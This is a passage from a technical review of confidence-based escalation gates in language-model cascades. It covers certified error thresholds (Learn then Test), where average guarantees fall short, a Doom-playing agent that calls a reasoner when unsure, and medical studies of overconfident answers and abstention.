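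The researchers used 5,582 labelled questions to choose thresholds and another 8,359 to test them. The questions included routine decisions (such as routing a customer's request), public reasoning benchmarks, chess puzzles, and multi-step problems written by a program. Qwen3.5-27B got 62.2% of the test questions right on the fast path (64.2% with rotation) and 82.7% after reasoning.

### Testing thresholds from strict to loose

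If the gate uses the loosest threshold at which no more than 5% of the accepted answers in the labelled data are wrong, its true error rate is about as likely to be above 5% as below it. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured how often this obvious method fails by drawing thousands of calibration samples from the same labelled questions. They counted a method as failing an evaluation if the thresholds it chose missed the target error rate in clearly more than 5% of the samples. The obvious method failed in 147 of 190 evaluations, while Learn then Test, the procedure that *ThinkJev* uses, failed in none.

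*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tries to reject, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that it is unsafe, meaning that more than 5% of the answers it accepts are wrong. The operator lists the thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at any errors. For each threshold, the operator counts the accepted answers and how many are wrong, then calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were 5%. If that probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes and the operator moves to the next. Testing stops at the first failure, and the gate uses the last threshold that passed. The following numbers are invented.

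| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 3.7% | Passes |
| 0.97 | 200 | 4 | 2.6% | Passes |
| 0.95 | 300 | 9 | 6.5% | Fails |
| 0.90 | 500 | 15 | – | Not tested |

The gate would use a threshold of 0.97. The threshold of 0.95 fails even though only 3% of its accepted answers were wrong, because 300 answers are too few to rule out a true error rate of 5%. The threshold of 0.90 would have passed on its own, but the procedure stops before testing it.

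The guarantee depends on stopping at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can be chosen only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The operator can therefore test any number of thresholds without making each test stricter. With at least 95% probability over the choice of labelled data, at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong. This holds for any model and any confidence score, although the gate accepts fewer answers when the score is poor.

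*ThinkJev* also corrects for questions that resemble each other. If a program writes ten versions of one problem, a model that gets one wrong will probably get others wrong too, so ten right answers are weaker evidence than right answers to ten unrelated problems. The researchers therefore use the number of distinct groups of similar questions as the sample size and scale the error count to match. Even with no errors, a threshold needs 59 accepted groups to pass at a 5% error target and about 300 at a 1% target.

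### How much each model could answer alone

The table gives the share of test questions that each model could answer on the fast path, followed by the error rate of those answers.

| Target | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 6.9% (0.5% wrong) |
| 2% | none | none | 3.5% (0.0%) | 10.5% (1.0%) |
| 5% | 6.5% (1.1%) | none | 24.5% (3.9%) | 23.2% (4.2%) |
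| 10% | 16.6% (8.3%) | 17.0% (6.8%) | 38.3% (9.9%) | 37.6% (10.5%) |

At the 5% target, Qwen3.5-27B answered about 2,050 questions directly and got about 80 of them wrong. Even if reasoning could have fixed all 80, the capture rate would be about 95%, compared with 75.5% for a gate that escalated the same number at random. But the gate still sends three quarters of the questions to the slow path.

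Qwen3.8-27B got 10.5% of its accepted answers wrong, exceeding its 10% target by roughly 16 errors. The researchers report this as a violation, but it is weak evidence against the method because the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 9.5% to 11.7% and the guarantee allows one failure in twenty. If each of the table's ten certified thresholds had an independent 5% chance of failing, at least one would fail 40% of the time.

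Qwen3.5-9B could answer nothing at the 5% target, although the smaller Qwen3.5-4B could. If a few of a model's most confident answers are wrong, the test fails at a strict threshold and never reaches looser ones that might have passed. To address this, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe starting the sequence at several points and dividing the 5% allowance among them. Brom and Weigang tried checking every threshold and taking the loosest that passed a similar test. This accepted more answers on average in 128 of the 190 evaluations and fewer in none, but it has no guarantee.

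Guaranteeing an error rate can greatly reduce coverage. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, JEV matched requests to one of 150 intents. With a threshold chosen on separate data but no guarantee, it accepted 93% of its answers, and 4.9% of those were wrong. With a guarantee of at most 5% errors at 90% confidence, it accepted only 53%, and 0.9% of those were wrong. The study tested 50 thresholds and held each to a stricter standard, which loses more coverage than testing them in a fixed order.

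### What an average guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the average error rate over all accepted answers. Suppose a gate accepts answers to 900 easy questions, of which 2% are wrong, and to 100 hard questions, of which 30% are wrong. The total is 18 + 30 = 48 errors in 1,000 answers, or 4.8%, which meets a 5% target. But when the gate accepts an answer to a hard question, that answer still has a 30% chance of being wrong.

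If hard questions become more common, the average error rate also exceeds the limit. With 800 easy answers and 200 hard ones, the same error rates give 76 errors, or 7.6%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that a single threshold let individual groups exceed the error limit in 47% of resampled trials after a moderate change in the mix of questions.

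An operator can instead set a guarantee for each group, as *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does for systems that save on reasoning. This takes more labelled data, since at a 5% target each group needs at least 59 accepted answers of its own. It also requires knowing which group a new question belongs to. If nobody has defined the groups, the method has to learn them, which either uses some of the labelled data or may leave gaps in the guarantee.

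The guarantee also limits wrong answers in general and does not directly limit how many fixable errors the gate misses, which is what the capture rate measures. If reasoning could fix only 60 errors in the whole workload and 48 of them were among the accepted answers, the gate would miss 80% of the fixable errors and still meet its target. The guarantee does not cover escalated questions either. Qwen3.5-27B gets 17.3% of all questions wrong after reasoning, and a certified threshold on the fast path does not reduce those errors.

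Other guarantees can measure the error rate over all questions instead of accepted answers. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) limits the probability that a random question ends in an accepted wrong answer. If the 1,000 accepted answers in the example came from 4,000 questions, the 48 errors would be 4.8% by the *ThinkJev* measure but 1.2% by this one. The paper also divides the allowed error among the models in a chain, because a limit for the whole system does not show which model the errors come from.

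Finally, new questions have to resemble the labelled ones. The *ThinkJev* test meets this condition because the researchers split the same sources into two parts. Brom and Weigang tested cases that don't meet it. A JEV gate calibrated on English requests to a voice assistant met its 95% accuracy guarantee in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional variants, and ordinary typing errors were enough to break a guarantee calibrated on clean text. Even on new questions of the same general kind, Learn then Test met its guarantee in only four of six cases.

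### Misses at four levels of difficulty

*ThinkJev* sets difficulty with a program instead of human judges. The program writes eight kinds of problem in English and Chinese, including date arithmetic, counting rows that meet a condition, applying rules with exceptions, and scheduling. One of the easiest problems is about a baker who has 12 full trays of 17 rolls and 7 extra rolls, and sells 110. Each of the four levels adds steps, such as more table rows, more rules or a unit conversion. Code also computes the right answers, so the labels are reliable. For numerical problems, it bases the wrong options on common mistakes.

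The researchers report results by level for a second gate, whose threshold is set to keep average accuracy within one point of always reasoning, as in the Lewis-Lim experiments. For Qwen3.5-27B, this gate accepted 37.6% of all test answers, and the gate certified at a 10% target accepted 38.3%. Both gates apply a cut-off to the same score, so they accept nearly the same answers, and the results by level should apply to the certified gate with little change.

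The next table combines the English and Chinese problems. At the first three levels, reasoning got every problem right, so every error the gate made was a missed escalation.

| Level | Fast path right | Slow path right | Escalated | Accepted answers | Missed escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.7% | 100% | 50.2% | 293 | 4 (1% of accepted) |
| 2 | 65.7% | 100% | 63.4% | 222 | 36 (16%) |
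| 3 | 41.5% | 100% | 85.6% | 87 | 25 (29%) |
| 4 | 41.7% | 98.3% | 92.2% | 46 | at least 14 (30%) |

The gate escalated more as problems got harder, but the answers it still accepted became much less reliable. At levels 3 and 4, about 30% of accepted answers were errors that reasoning would have corrected, so the 30% in the invented example above is realistic for a gate that meets a 10% target on average.

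Level 2 had the most misses and the lowest capture rate, about 83%, compared with 98%, 93% and 96% at levels 1, 3 and 4. These rates are approximate because the paper gives fast errors by level only for the unrotated prompt. The fast path was nearly as accurate at level 2 as at level 1, but its confident answers were wrong far more often. Perhaps one added rule or condition is easy to overlook, so the answer still seems obvious, whereas several added steps make the model visibly unsure.

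The pattern depends on the model. Qwen3.5-4B escalated more than 98% of the problems at levels 3 and 4, so it could miss very few there. Its gate did worse than always reasoning mainly on the easier problems, with 14 fewer right answers at level 1, 11 fewer at level 2, 3 fewer at level 3, and the same number at level 4.

The larger model's fast path did about equally well at difficulty levels 1 and 2, and levels 3 and 4 were also about equal to each other, so for that model the four levels behave more like two.

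Over the whole test, the larger model's gate was 1.1 points less accurate than always reasoning. It lost 0.1 points on routine decisions, 0.2 on the public benchmarks and 2.6 on the multi-step questions. Over 90% of the lost answers were on multi-step questions. All of those were on program-written problems, since the gate lost no accuracy on chess.

### Wrong answers that reasoning cannot fix

Before the experiments, the researchers set a goal for the gate to escalate at most half of the questions while keeping accuracy within 1.5 points of always reasoning. All four models met the accuracy condition but escalated between 60.6% and 75.1% of the questions. The paper's main explanation is that low confidence indicates a wrong answer, which reasoning may or may not fix.

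| Task | Fast path right | Slow path right | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date comparison | 35.5% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 37.5% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 60.7% | 85.5% | 78.6% |
| Simulated business workflows | 71.2% | 73.3% | 61.5% |
| Chess puzzles | 40.4% | 45.8% | 97.8% |
| Routing requests (CLINC150) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 9.8% |

The fast path usually fails on both date comparison and chess, and its confidence is low, so the gate escalates nearly all questions of both kinds. But reasoning fixes almost all the date errors and few of the chess errors. If an operator had 1,000 questions of each kind and could escalate only 1,000 in total, escalating the date questions would add 635 right answers, compared with 54 for the chess questions.

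Over the whole test, Qwen3.5-27B made about 3,160 errors on the fast path, and reasoning corrected 1,971 of them, or 62%. It corrected 78% of the errors on multi-step questions, 56% on the public benchmarks and only 31% on routine decisions. Reasoning also turned 260 right answers into wrong ones. Of these, 99 were on routine decisions, where it corrected 183 errors, so escalating a doubtful answer is much less likely to help there.

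Whether an error is fixable depends on the slow path as much as on the question. Qwen3.8-27B got 36.6% of the chess puzzles right on the fast path and 49.0% after reasoning. It did worse than Qwen3.5-27B on the fast path but better after reasoning, and its gain was more than twice as large. An operator who replaces the slow path should therefore measure missed escalations again, even if the fast path and the gate stay the same.

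As a simple alternative to confidence, the researchers asked the same model whether it could decide a question reliably at a glance, without calculation, counting or chaining rules. With Qwen3.5-27B, this check was worse than confidence at detecting wrong fast answers (AUROC 0.705 against 0.803) but better at choosing which questions to escalate. It scored 0.491 and confidence scored 0.436 on a scale where random escalation scores 0 and an oracle scores 1. It also beat confidence on Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B and tied with it on Qwen3.5-4B. The check seems to identify the problems on which reasoning helps.

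Combining the two signals helped less than one might expect. The researchers trained the combination to predict whether the fast answer was right, so it relied almost entirely on confidence and scored only 0.449. A combination trained to predict the gain from reasoning might do better, but they did not test one.

### Escalating by expected benefit

*Benchmarking System One decision models* also writes its identity for a gate's accuracy in a form that separates how often the gate escalates from how much good this does:

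A = A₁ + e × Δ,

where A is the accuracy with the gate, A₁ the accuracy of the fast path, e the share of questions escalated, and Δ the accuracy gained on the escalated questions. For Qwen3.5-27B, A₁ is 64.2%, e is 0.624 and A is 81.6%, so Δ is 27.9 points. Reasoning on the remaining questions would have raised accuracy on them by only 2.9 points. Confidence therefore does separate questions by benefit to a useful degree, even though it fails on chess.

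The formula also shows that a gate can escalate fewer questions and still raise overall accuracy more. Escalating 20% of questions, with an average gain of 40 points on those questions, adds 8 points to overall accuracy, while escalating 60% with an average gain of 10 points adds 6.

The best rule follows from the same idea. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that a system should escalate a question when

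P(slow answer right) − P(fast answer right) > c,

where c is the cost of running the slow path, expressed as the accuracy gain that would justify it. Suppose c is 0.1, and the averages in the task table are the probabilities for each question. The difference is 0.635 for a date comparison, which the system should escalate, and 0.054 for a chess puzzle, which it should not. A rule based on confidence sees only the fast path's probabilities, 0.355 and 0.404, and treats the two almost the same.

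Confidence is enough if the slow path is about equally likely to be right on every question. The first term is then constant, so the questions with the lowest confidence have the most to gain. The program-written problems nearly meet this condition, since the model got at least 98% of them right at every level when it reasoned. The misses in the table of levels therefore come mainly from misplaced confidence, and a better estimate of the slow path's accuracy would not have prevented them. The condition no longer holds when the same gate also handles chess.

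Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated the failure with image classifiers. Their second model had seen every training picture of dogs but only a small fraction of the others. A confidence gate sent it all kinds of pictures that the first model was unsure about, including many it could not help with. Unreliable labels cause a similar problem. Neither model can predict a random label, so escalating these cases because confidence is low does not help. This may partly explain the trouble with the simulated business workflows in *ThinkJev*, whose labels come from a language model. *Benchmarking System One decision models* reports that new answers from that model match its own labels only 73.5% of the time.

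The system can learn to estimate the slow path's chance of success without running it. Jitkrittum and colleagues ran both models on a set of labelled pictures and trained a small network to use the first model's probabilities to predict the difference in correctness between the two. This worked better than using confidence when the second model was a specialist, when labels were noisy, or when the mix of classes changed. It helped little when the second model was good at everything. The network could also overfit, learning patterns in the labelled pictures that did not hold for new ones.

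A rule based on benefit conflicts with a guaranteed error rate on questions like the chess puzzles. Reasoning hardly helps with them, so the benefit rule would keep them on the fast path, where about 60% of the answers are wrong. A gate that guarantees at most 5% errors has to escalate them, even though the slow path also gets more than half of them wrong. An operator who needs reliable answers to such questions has to send them elsewhere, such as to a person or, for chess, a chess program.

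## A game-playing agent that calls a reasoner when unsure

The gates described so far handle separate questions, where a wrong answer doesn't affect the next question, but an agent's bad decision changes the situation it faces next. Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, put a gate into an agent that plays the shooting game Doom. A small, fast model makes a decision every half second. When the gate opens, a larger reasoning model chooses a plan while the game keeps running. Bailo is an independent researcher who worked alone on home computers. Anthropic's model Claude helped with the code, the analysis and a first draft. The code and data are public.

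### Nine hundred questions from recorded games

The fast models, or *actors*, are "System One" decision models, the same type as JEV. Bailo tested nine open models, with 0.15 to 9 billion parameters and no training on the game. Two are versions of Laya, "base" and "typed-decisions". Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *TypedBench*, tried Laya as a fast path on questions about phishing emails. Escalating a third of Laya's answers to JEV closed half of the accuracy gap between them. But nearly every request included at least one doubtful answer and so still needed a call to JEV.

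Bailo first tested the actors on 900 questions from 42 games. Each question describes the game in text, including the player's health and any visible enemies, items and doors, and lists the options. The actor chooses a command in 600 questions and a weapon in the other 300. A program with fixed rules supplied the right answers: fight visible threats, collect only what is needed, open doors that block the way, and otherwise go to the exit. It never counts exploring, retreating or waiting as correct, although the actor may choose them. So "accuracy" here means agreement with one style of play, which a sensible player could disagree with.

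The reasoners were Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B, each allowed up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning. Qwen3.6 got 69% of the command questions right. Gemma got 50%, partly because it ran out of tokens on a third of the questions. The best actors got about 60%. Nearly all the actors chose to collect items too often, 1.6 to 1.8 times as often as if they had picked their wrong answers at random.

### Five triggers

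In live play, the gate can open for any of five reasons.

| Trigger | When it opens the gate |
|---|---|
| Unsure | The actor's top probability is below a threshold for three decisions in a row |
| Stuck | The player moves less than 48 map units in 5 seconds with no enemy in sight |
| Blocked | Three of the last six commands failed |
| Loop | At least 80% of the decisions in the last 15 seconds were the same command |
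| Novelty | The player reaches no new area of the map for 15 seconds |

Only the first trigger uses confidence, and a single confident mistake gets past it. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and five decisions in a row have top probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. The trigger doesn't fire because the 0.9 restarts the count of low-confidence decisions. If the 0.9 decision is wrong, the trigger misses it, and the mistake also keeps the low-confidence decisions around it from setting off the trigger. A single low-confidence mistake also gets past the trigger if the decisions next to it are confident.

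Waiting for three decisions before escalating makes sense in a game where the actor can choose a new action after half a second and reasoning takes much longer. It is riskier when an action cannot be undone. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), on which Bailo's trigger is based, escalates after a single uncertain step, and the large model replaces the action before the agent carries it out. On household tasks in a text game, the *ReDAct* agent matched the large model's success rate while escalating about 15% of steps.

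Even this stricter rule accepts a confident mistake. On the household tasks, escalations came mostly late in an attempt. Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute this to the small model becoming less certain as a failing attempt goes on. If a confident early mistake caused the failure, the gate may call the reasoner only after the step where help would have mattered most. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise warns that agents make mistakes "early, confidently, and irreversibly".

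### Confidence that depends on the kind of situation

Five of the actors had similar accuracy on the command questions, but their confidence scores differed greatly in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one. The "within category" column compares only answers to questions of the same kind, such as two questions where the right command is to open a door.

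| Actor | Accuracy | AUROC, overall | AUROC, within category | AUROC, overall, options shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base | 56% | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Laya, typed-decisions | 59% | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Clef-Flash | 54% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.52 |

The base Laya has the best overall score but the worst score within categories. Its confidence is high on fights and doors, which it handles well, and low on exits and items, which it handles badly. Within a single category, its confidence barely predicts which answers are wrong.

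For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions about fights, always with a confidence of 0.8, and gets 90 right. It also answers 100 questions about exits, always with a confidence of 0.4, and gets 10 right. Within each category, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Overall, the 100 right and 100 wrong answers make 10,000 pairs. In 8,100 pairs, a right answer about a fight has higher confidence than a wrong answer about an exit. Another 1,800 pairs are ties within a category and count half. In the last 100, a right answer about an exit has lower confidence than a wrong answer about a fight. The overall AUROC is (8,100 + 900)/10,000 = 0.90.

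A gate with a threshold of 0.6 would escalate all the exit questions and none of the fights. If the reasoner could fix every error, the gate would catch 90 of the 100 errors and miss the 10 in fights. If the agent then entered a level with 190 fights and 10 exits, the same error rates would produce 19 errors in fights and 9 at exits. The capture rate would drop from 90% to 32%, although neither the model nor the gate had changed.

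By contrast, the scores from Kev 9B and Strands Decider rank answers fairly well within a category but aren't comparable across categories. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns in its appendix that pooling questions of unequal difficulty can reverse the order of two methods, as it does here for Strands Decider and the base Laya. The base Laya's within-category figure of 0.52 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.63) is limited too, because the model got none of the exit questions right and they therefore contribute no pairs.

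Training an agent to state its confidence more accurately can produce the same pattern. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for predicting whether it would finish a household task in a text game. The AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the reward. The model got better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but showed no clear improvement at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. In a second game, training did help it distinguish between attempts, but only in the early steps.

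### Option order and a misleading pilot

The game always lists its options in the same order, with enemies first, and the first option is right in 41% of the command questions, so a model that leans towards the first option benefits. When Bailo shuffled the options, Strands Decider's accuracy fell from 59% to 38%. The base Laya's overall AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.72, while Kev 9B's rose from 0.61 to 0.70. The smallest Kev model now had the best AUROC, at 0.77, although its accuracy was only 39%.

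JEV is also sensitive to the order of answer options. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, gave it 1,987 cybersecurity questions with the options in four rotated orders. Its answer changed at least once on 37.4% of them, compared with 9.2% when they repeated an identical prompt four times. Accuracy varied by less than a percentage point between the orders, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. JEV favoured the first option when its top probability was below 0.5 but not when it was 0.9 or higher. Rotating the options only for the 40% of questions with the lowest confidence raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.0%, nearly as much as rotating them for every question. A system could try this before calling a reasoner.

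The number of test questions matters too. Bailo's pilot had 130 questions, only 80 of them about commands. The typed-decisions Laya had a higher AUROC than the base Laya in the pilot (0.87 against 0.82), but a lower one on the larger set (0.77 against 0.89). Bailo had used the pilot to choose the main actor for the live games.

### Escalating the least confident 30%

Bailo next had Qwen3.6 answer the 30% of command questions on which each actor was least confident, with no time limit. With the base Laya, accuracy rose from 56% to 75%, which was 15 points higher than with random escalation. The gain over random escalation was 5 points for the typed-decisions Laya and zero for Kev 9B and Strands Decider, the two most accurate actors. Across the nine actors and both option orders, the rank correlation between overall AUROC and the gain over random escalation was 0.87. The base Laya discriminated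 poorly within categories, but this did little harm because its accuracy ranged from 0% on exits to 98% on fights.

Bailo doesn't report a capture rate, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. A perfect selector that escalated 180 of the base Laya's 264 mistakes would reach 76%, or about 120 more right answers. If those 180 mistakes are typical, the reasoner can fix two thirds of all 264, or about 176. The real gate gained about 114 right answers, so it missed at most about a third of the fixable errors. By the same estimate, reasoning on every question would have changed nearly 100 right answers to wrong ones. This would explain why the gated system scored higher than Qwen3.6 alone, which scored 69%, though the difference is within the margin of error.

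These results somewhat overstate the gate's benefit, since Bailo chose the actor and the 30% rate on the same questions. Choosing them on half of the games and testing on the other half gave a gain of 13 points over random, with a 95% interval from 8 to 18. With shuffled options, the gain was 8 points, and the combination did slightly worse than the reasoner alone. The original gain of 15 points fell to 7 when Qwen3.6 answered without reasoning, so reasoning accounted for about half of it.

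### Thirty-three live games

Qwen3.6 wrote a median of 1,300 tokens per decision, which made it too slow to handle 30% of the decisions in a game that needs two per second. In live play, each call to the reasoner therefore sets a plan that can guide many decisions. In most versions, the agent follows the plan until the plan succeeds, it becomes impossible, 45 seconds pass, or the player suddenly takes heavy damage. In the control version, the gate opens for the same reasons, but the agent gets a fixed command to explore instead of a plan from the reasoner.

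Each version played three games of 180 seconds on one map. The table gives averages per game.

| Version | Map areas visited | Doors opened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed-decisions Laya alone | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| With reasoner, uncertainty trigger only | 66 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| With reasoner, four progress triggers only | 83 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| With reasoner, all five triggers | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| With fixed "explore" command | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 |
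| Base Laya alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| With reasoner, all five triggers | 66 | 8.7 | 0.7 |
| With fixed "explore" command | 81 | 9.0 | 3.7 |

No version reached the exit. The fixed command covered at least as much of the map as the reasoner and opened more doors, so most of the progress seems to come from committing to explore. The agent died less often with the reasoner, but three games per version are too few to be sure the difference is real. Offline accuracy was a poor measure of how useful a command was in these games, because exploring is never labeled correct even though it was the most useful command in play.

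Many failures came after the agent had called the reasoner. In the table's three versions of the typed-decisions Laya with a reasoner, closed doors stopped 25 plans. The game's feedback suggested opening the door, but the reasoner did so only once. In 17 cases it decided it needed a key, because its prompt said some doors need one and the game doesn't report whether a door is locked. The plans were also out of date. In the versions with this advice and lasting plans, the typical plan took effect 9 to 29 seconds after the moment it was based on.

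### What a lack of progress reveals

A confidence score compares the options available at one moment. An actor that keeps choosing an item it can't reach may give that choice the same high probability every time. The four progress triggers can catch this because they check what the commands achieved. But they react only after several seconds or several failed commands, and they miss mistakes that keep the agent moving, such as walking into new territory in the wrong direction. The two kinds of trigger also overlap. The base Laya stood still for whole games on its own, and low confidence opened the gate for 17 of its 28 thoughts.

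In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used repetition alone to decide when a language model should take over from JEV, an agent playing three text games. If JEV has already taken an action twice in the same observed state and proposes it again, the language model chooses the next two actions. In one game, JEV was supposed to cool a tomato first, but it kept opening, closing and examining the microwave the tomato was in. The language model took the tomato out, and JEV then finished the task.

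| Share of tasks completed | Household tasks | Map reading | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV alone | 78% | 39% | 54% |
| Repeated action replaced by JEV's next choice | 89% | 62% | 66% |
| Language model takes over (average of seven models) | 99% | 99% | 84% |

The simple replacement rule achieved between 38% and 53% of the gain, so the language model contributed much more than a fixed rule could. This is probably because in the text games it could see which actions were possible and had a record of confirmed facts, whereas Bailo's reasoner had to guess about the doors. A trigger that fires only after repetition is too late to prevent an irreversible mistake. In cooking, where some actions cannot be undone, the gated system did 10 points worse than the language models in full control. In the other two games the difference was less than a point.

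The best moment to escalate is hard to find, even when every step has been recorded. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, intervened at each step of 1,864 recorded attempts at tasks and ran about 82,000 continuations to the end. On tasks in simulated apps, 14 uncertainty scores together identified failing attempts with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but no single score reliably identified the step where intervening would help most. For one kind of help, advice based on past failures, the best score had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the actual benefit. Intervening at a random step of a successful attempt lowered the result on average, so escalating more often to avoid misses can also spoil attempts that would have succeeded.

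## Medical questions with missing information and the price of a miss

A missed escalation wastes a few seconds of play in Doom, but in medicine it can lead to the wrong treatment, so an operator has to decide how large a chance of error is acceptable. A medical question may also lack a fact that the answer depends on, in which case the model should withhold an answer.

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested how confident five models are when warned that clinical information may be missing. They asked each model to answer 500 four-option questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams, and to state its confidence from 0 to 1. They then repeated the same questions, with the same right answers, under each of three increasingly strong warnings. The mildest noted that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest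 said the information might be insufficient to diagnose with certainty and told the model to answer cautiously if unsure.

The study tested confidence, not a running gate, and it had no slow path. Its main measure of danger is the *unsafe confident error rate* (UCER):

UCER = (wrong answers with a confidence of at least τ) / (all questions).

The researchers set τ to 0.8. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 would accept exactly the errors that UCER counts, so the last column of the table divides UCER by the error rate to give the share of errors that such a gate would let through. Each cell gives the result without a warning, then with the strongest warning. The two milder warnings gave broadly similar results.

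| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | UCER | Errors a 0.8 gate would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 80.9% → 79.8% | 3.4% → 2.8% | 20% → 17% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 90.9% → 89.5% | 18.0% → 13.0% | 83% → 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 90.1% → 86.0% | 24.8% → 16.2% | 84% → 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 90.8% → 89.5% | 22.2% → 21.2% | 89% → 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 98.7% → 97.1% | 49.8% → 49.2% | 99% → 98% |

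The gate would have accepted 17 of GPT-5's 86 errors, 90 of GPT-4o's 108 and 249 of Mistral's 251 without a warning. The paper does not report how many correct answers had confidence below 0.8, so the number of needless escalations is unknown. GPT-5's average confidence is so close to 0.8 that the gate might also have escalated many of its correct answers.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the warnings did not meaningfully reduce confidence. That is true of the averages, but a gate depends on which answers cross the threshold. GPT-4o-mini's average confidence fell by only 4 points, yet the number of errors the gate would have accepted fell from 124 to 81. A warning in the prompt might therefore help some gates, while adding an unknown number of extra escalations.

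### When the right option is missing

In a second test, the researchers replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Choosing this option counted as a correct abstention, and any other choice was an error.

| | Abstained | Mean confidence | UCER | Errors a 0.8 gate would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% | 67% |
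| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% | over 99% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% | 98% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but would have been safer behind a gate. The gate would have accepted 93 of GPT-5's 404 wrong answers, compared with 214 of GPT-4o's 309. Choosing the model with the lower calibration error would have meant choosing GPT-4o (0.486 against 0.600), which was less safe behind the gate. The Llama figures are less reliable. The paper reports an error rate of 79.8% for Llama, which can't be right because it is lower than the model's rate of confident errors. The 98% here assumes that every answer other than an abstention was an error.

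The choice of score also matters. Llama's average stated confidence was 97%, but the average probability it gave to its chosen letter was only 28%, barely above the 25% of an even split among four options. A gate that used this probability with a threshold of 0.8 would have escalated most of Llama's answers, right or wrong. The same gate would not have helped with the two GPT-4o models, whose probabilities were slightly higher than their stated confidence.

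The test has a weakness, because removing an option does not remove any information about the patient. A model that knows the answer might reasonably judge the information sufficient and choose the closest remaining option. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) used better wording in a similar test. Its substitute option was "None of the other answers is correct", and the option about insufficient information appeared only when the patient description was removed. Still, wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri et al., 2026) found that leading models rarely abstained even when the question itself was hidden.

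These errors would be missed escalations only if the slow path would have abstained or found the missing fact. Longer reasoning can reveal that a blood result is missing but can't supply it, so the best response may be to ask the patient. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three models from 2026 make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. The models saw each of 50 synthetic cases four times, with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the evidence, and at least two of them chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with all the evidence, Qwen asked for another fact half the time. It went on to make a diagnosis in 68% of cases when it could choose the extra fact and 57% when the fact was random, but its diagnoses were not reliably better. A gate that treats willingness to answer as a sign of accuracy could therefore start missing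 errors after the model has asked a question.

Counting such misses in free text is hard too. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four newer models reply, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On a sample of 50 replies, a panel of AI judges found that 24% were too definite given what was missing. A panel of two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, a physician, put the figure at 46%. An operator who used AI judges to audit a gate might find only about half of the problems that clinicians would. Some of the shortened messages could still be answered, but the two panels disagreed more on the clinical questions where information really was missing.

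### Clinical systems that escalate

Mallick and Roy (2026), in *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?*, simulated a gate on 1,113 reports from mouth cancer operations at a hospital in Kolkata. The fast path was Tev1, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads a report and chooses an option for each of 25 fields, such as tumour size. Alone, it got 91.7% of the fields right. The gate sent the 38% of answers with a probability below 0.94 to GLM-5.3-flash, a stronger model, which raised accuracy to 98.2%. GLM alone got 98.6%.

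They also simulated escalation to a human reviewer who is always right, so every remaining error is a missed escalation. With a threshold of 0.95, accuracy was 99.3%, which leaves about 195 misses among 27,825 answers, or one for every six reports. Tev1 made about 2,300 errors in total, so escalating 40% of answers caught about 92% of them.

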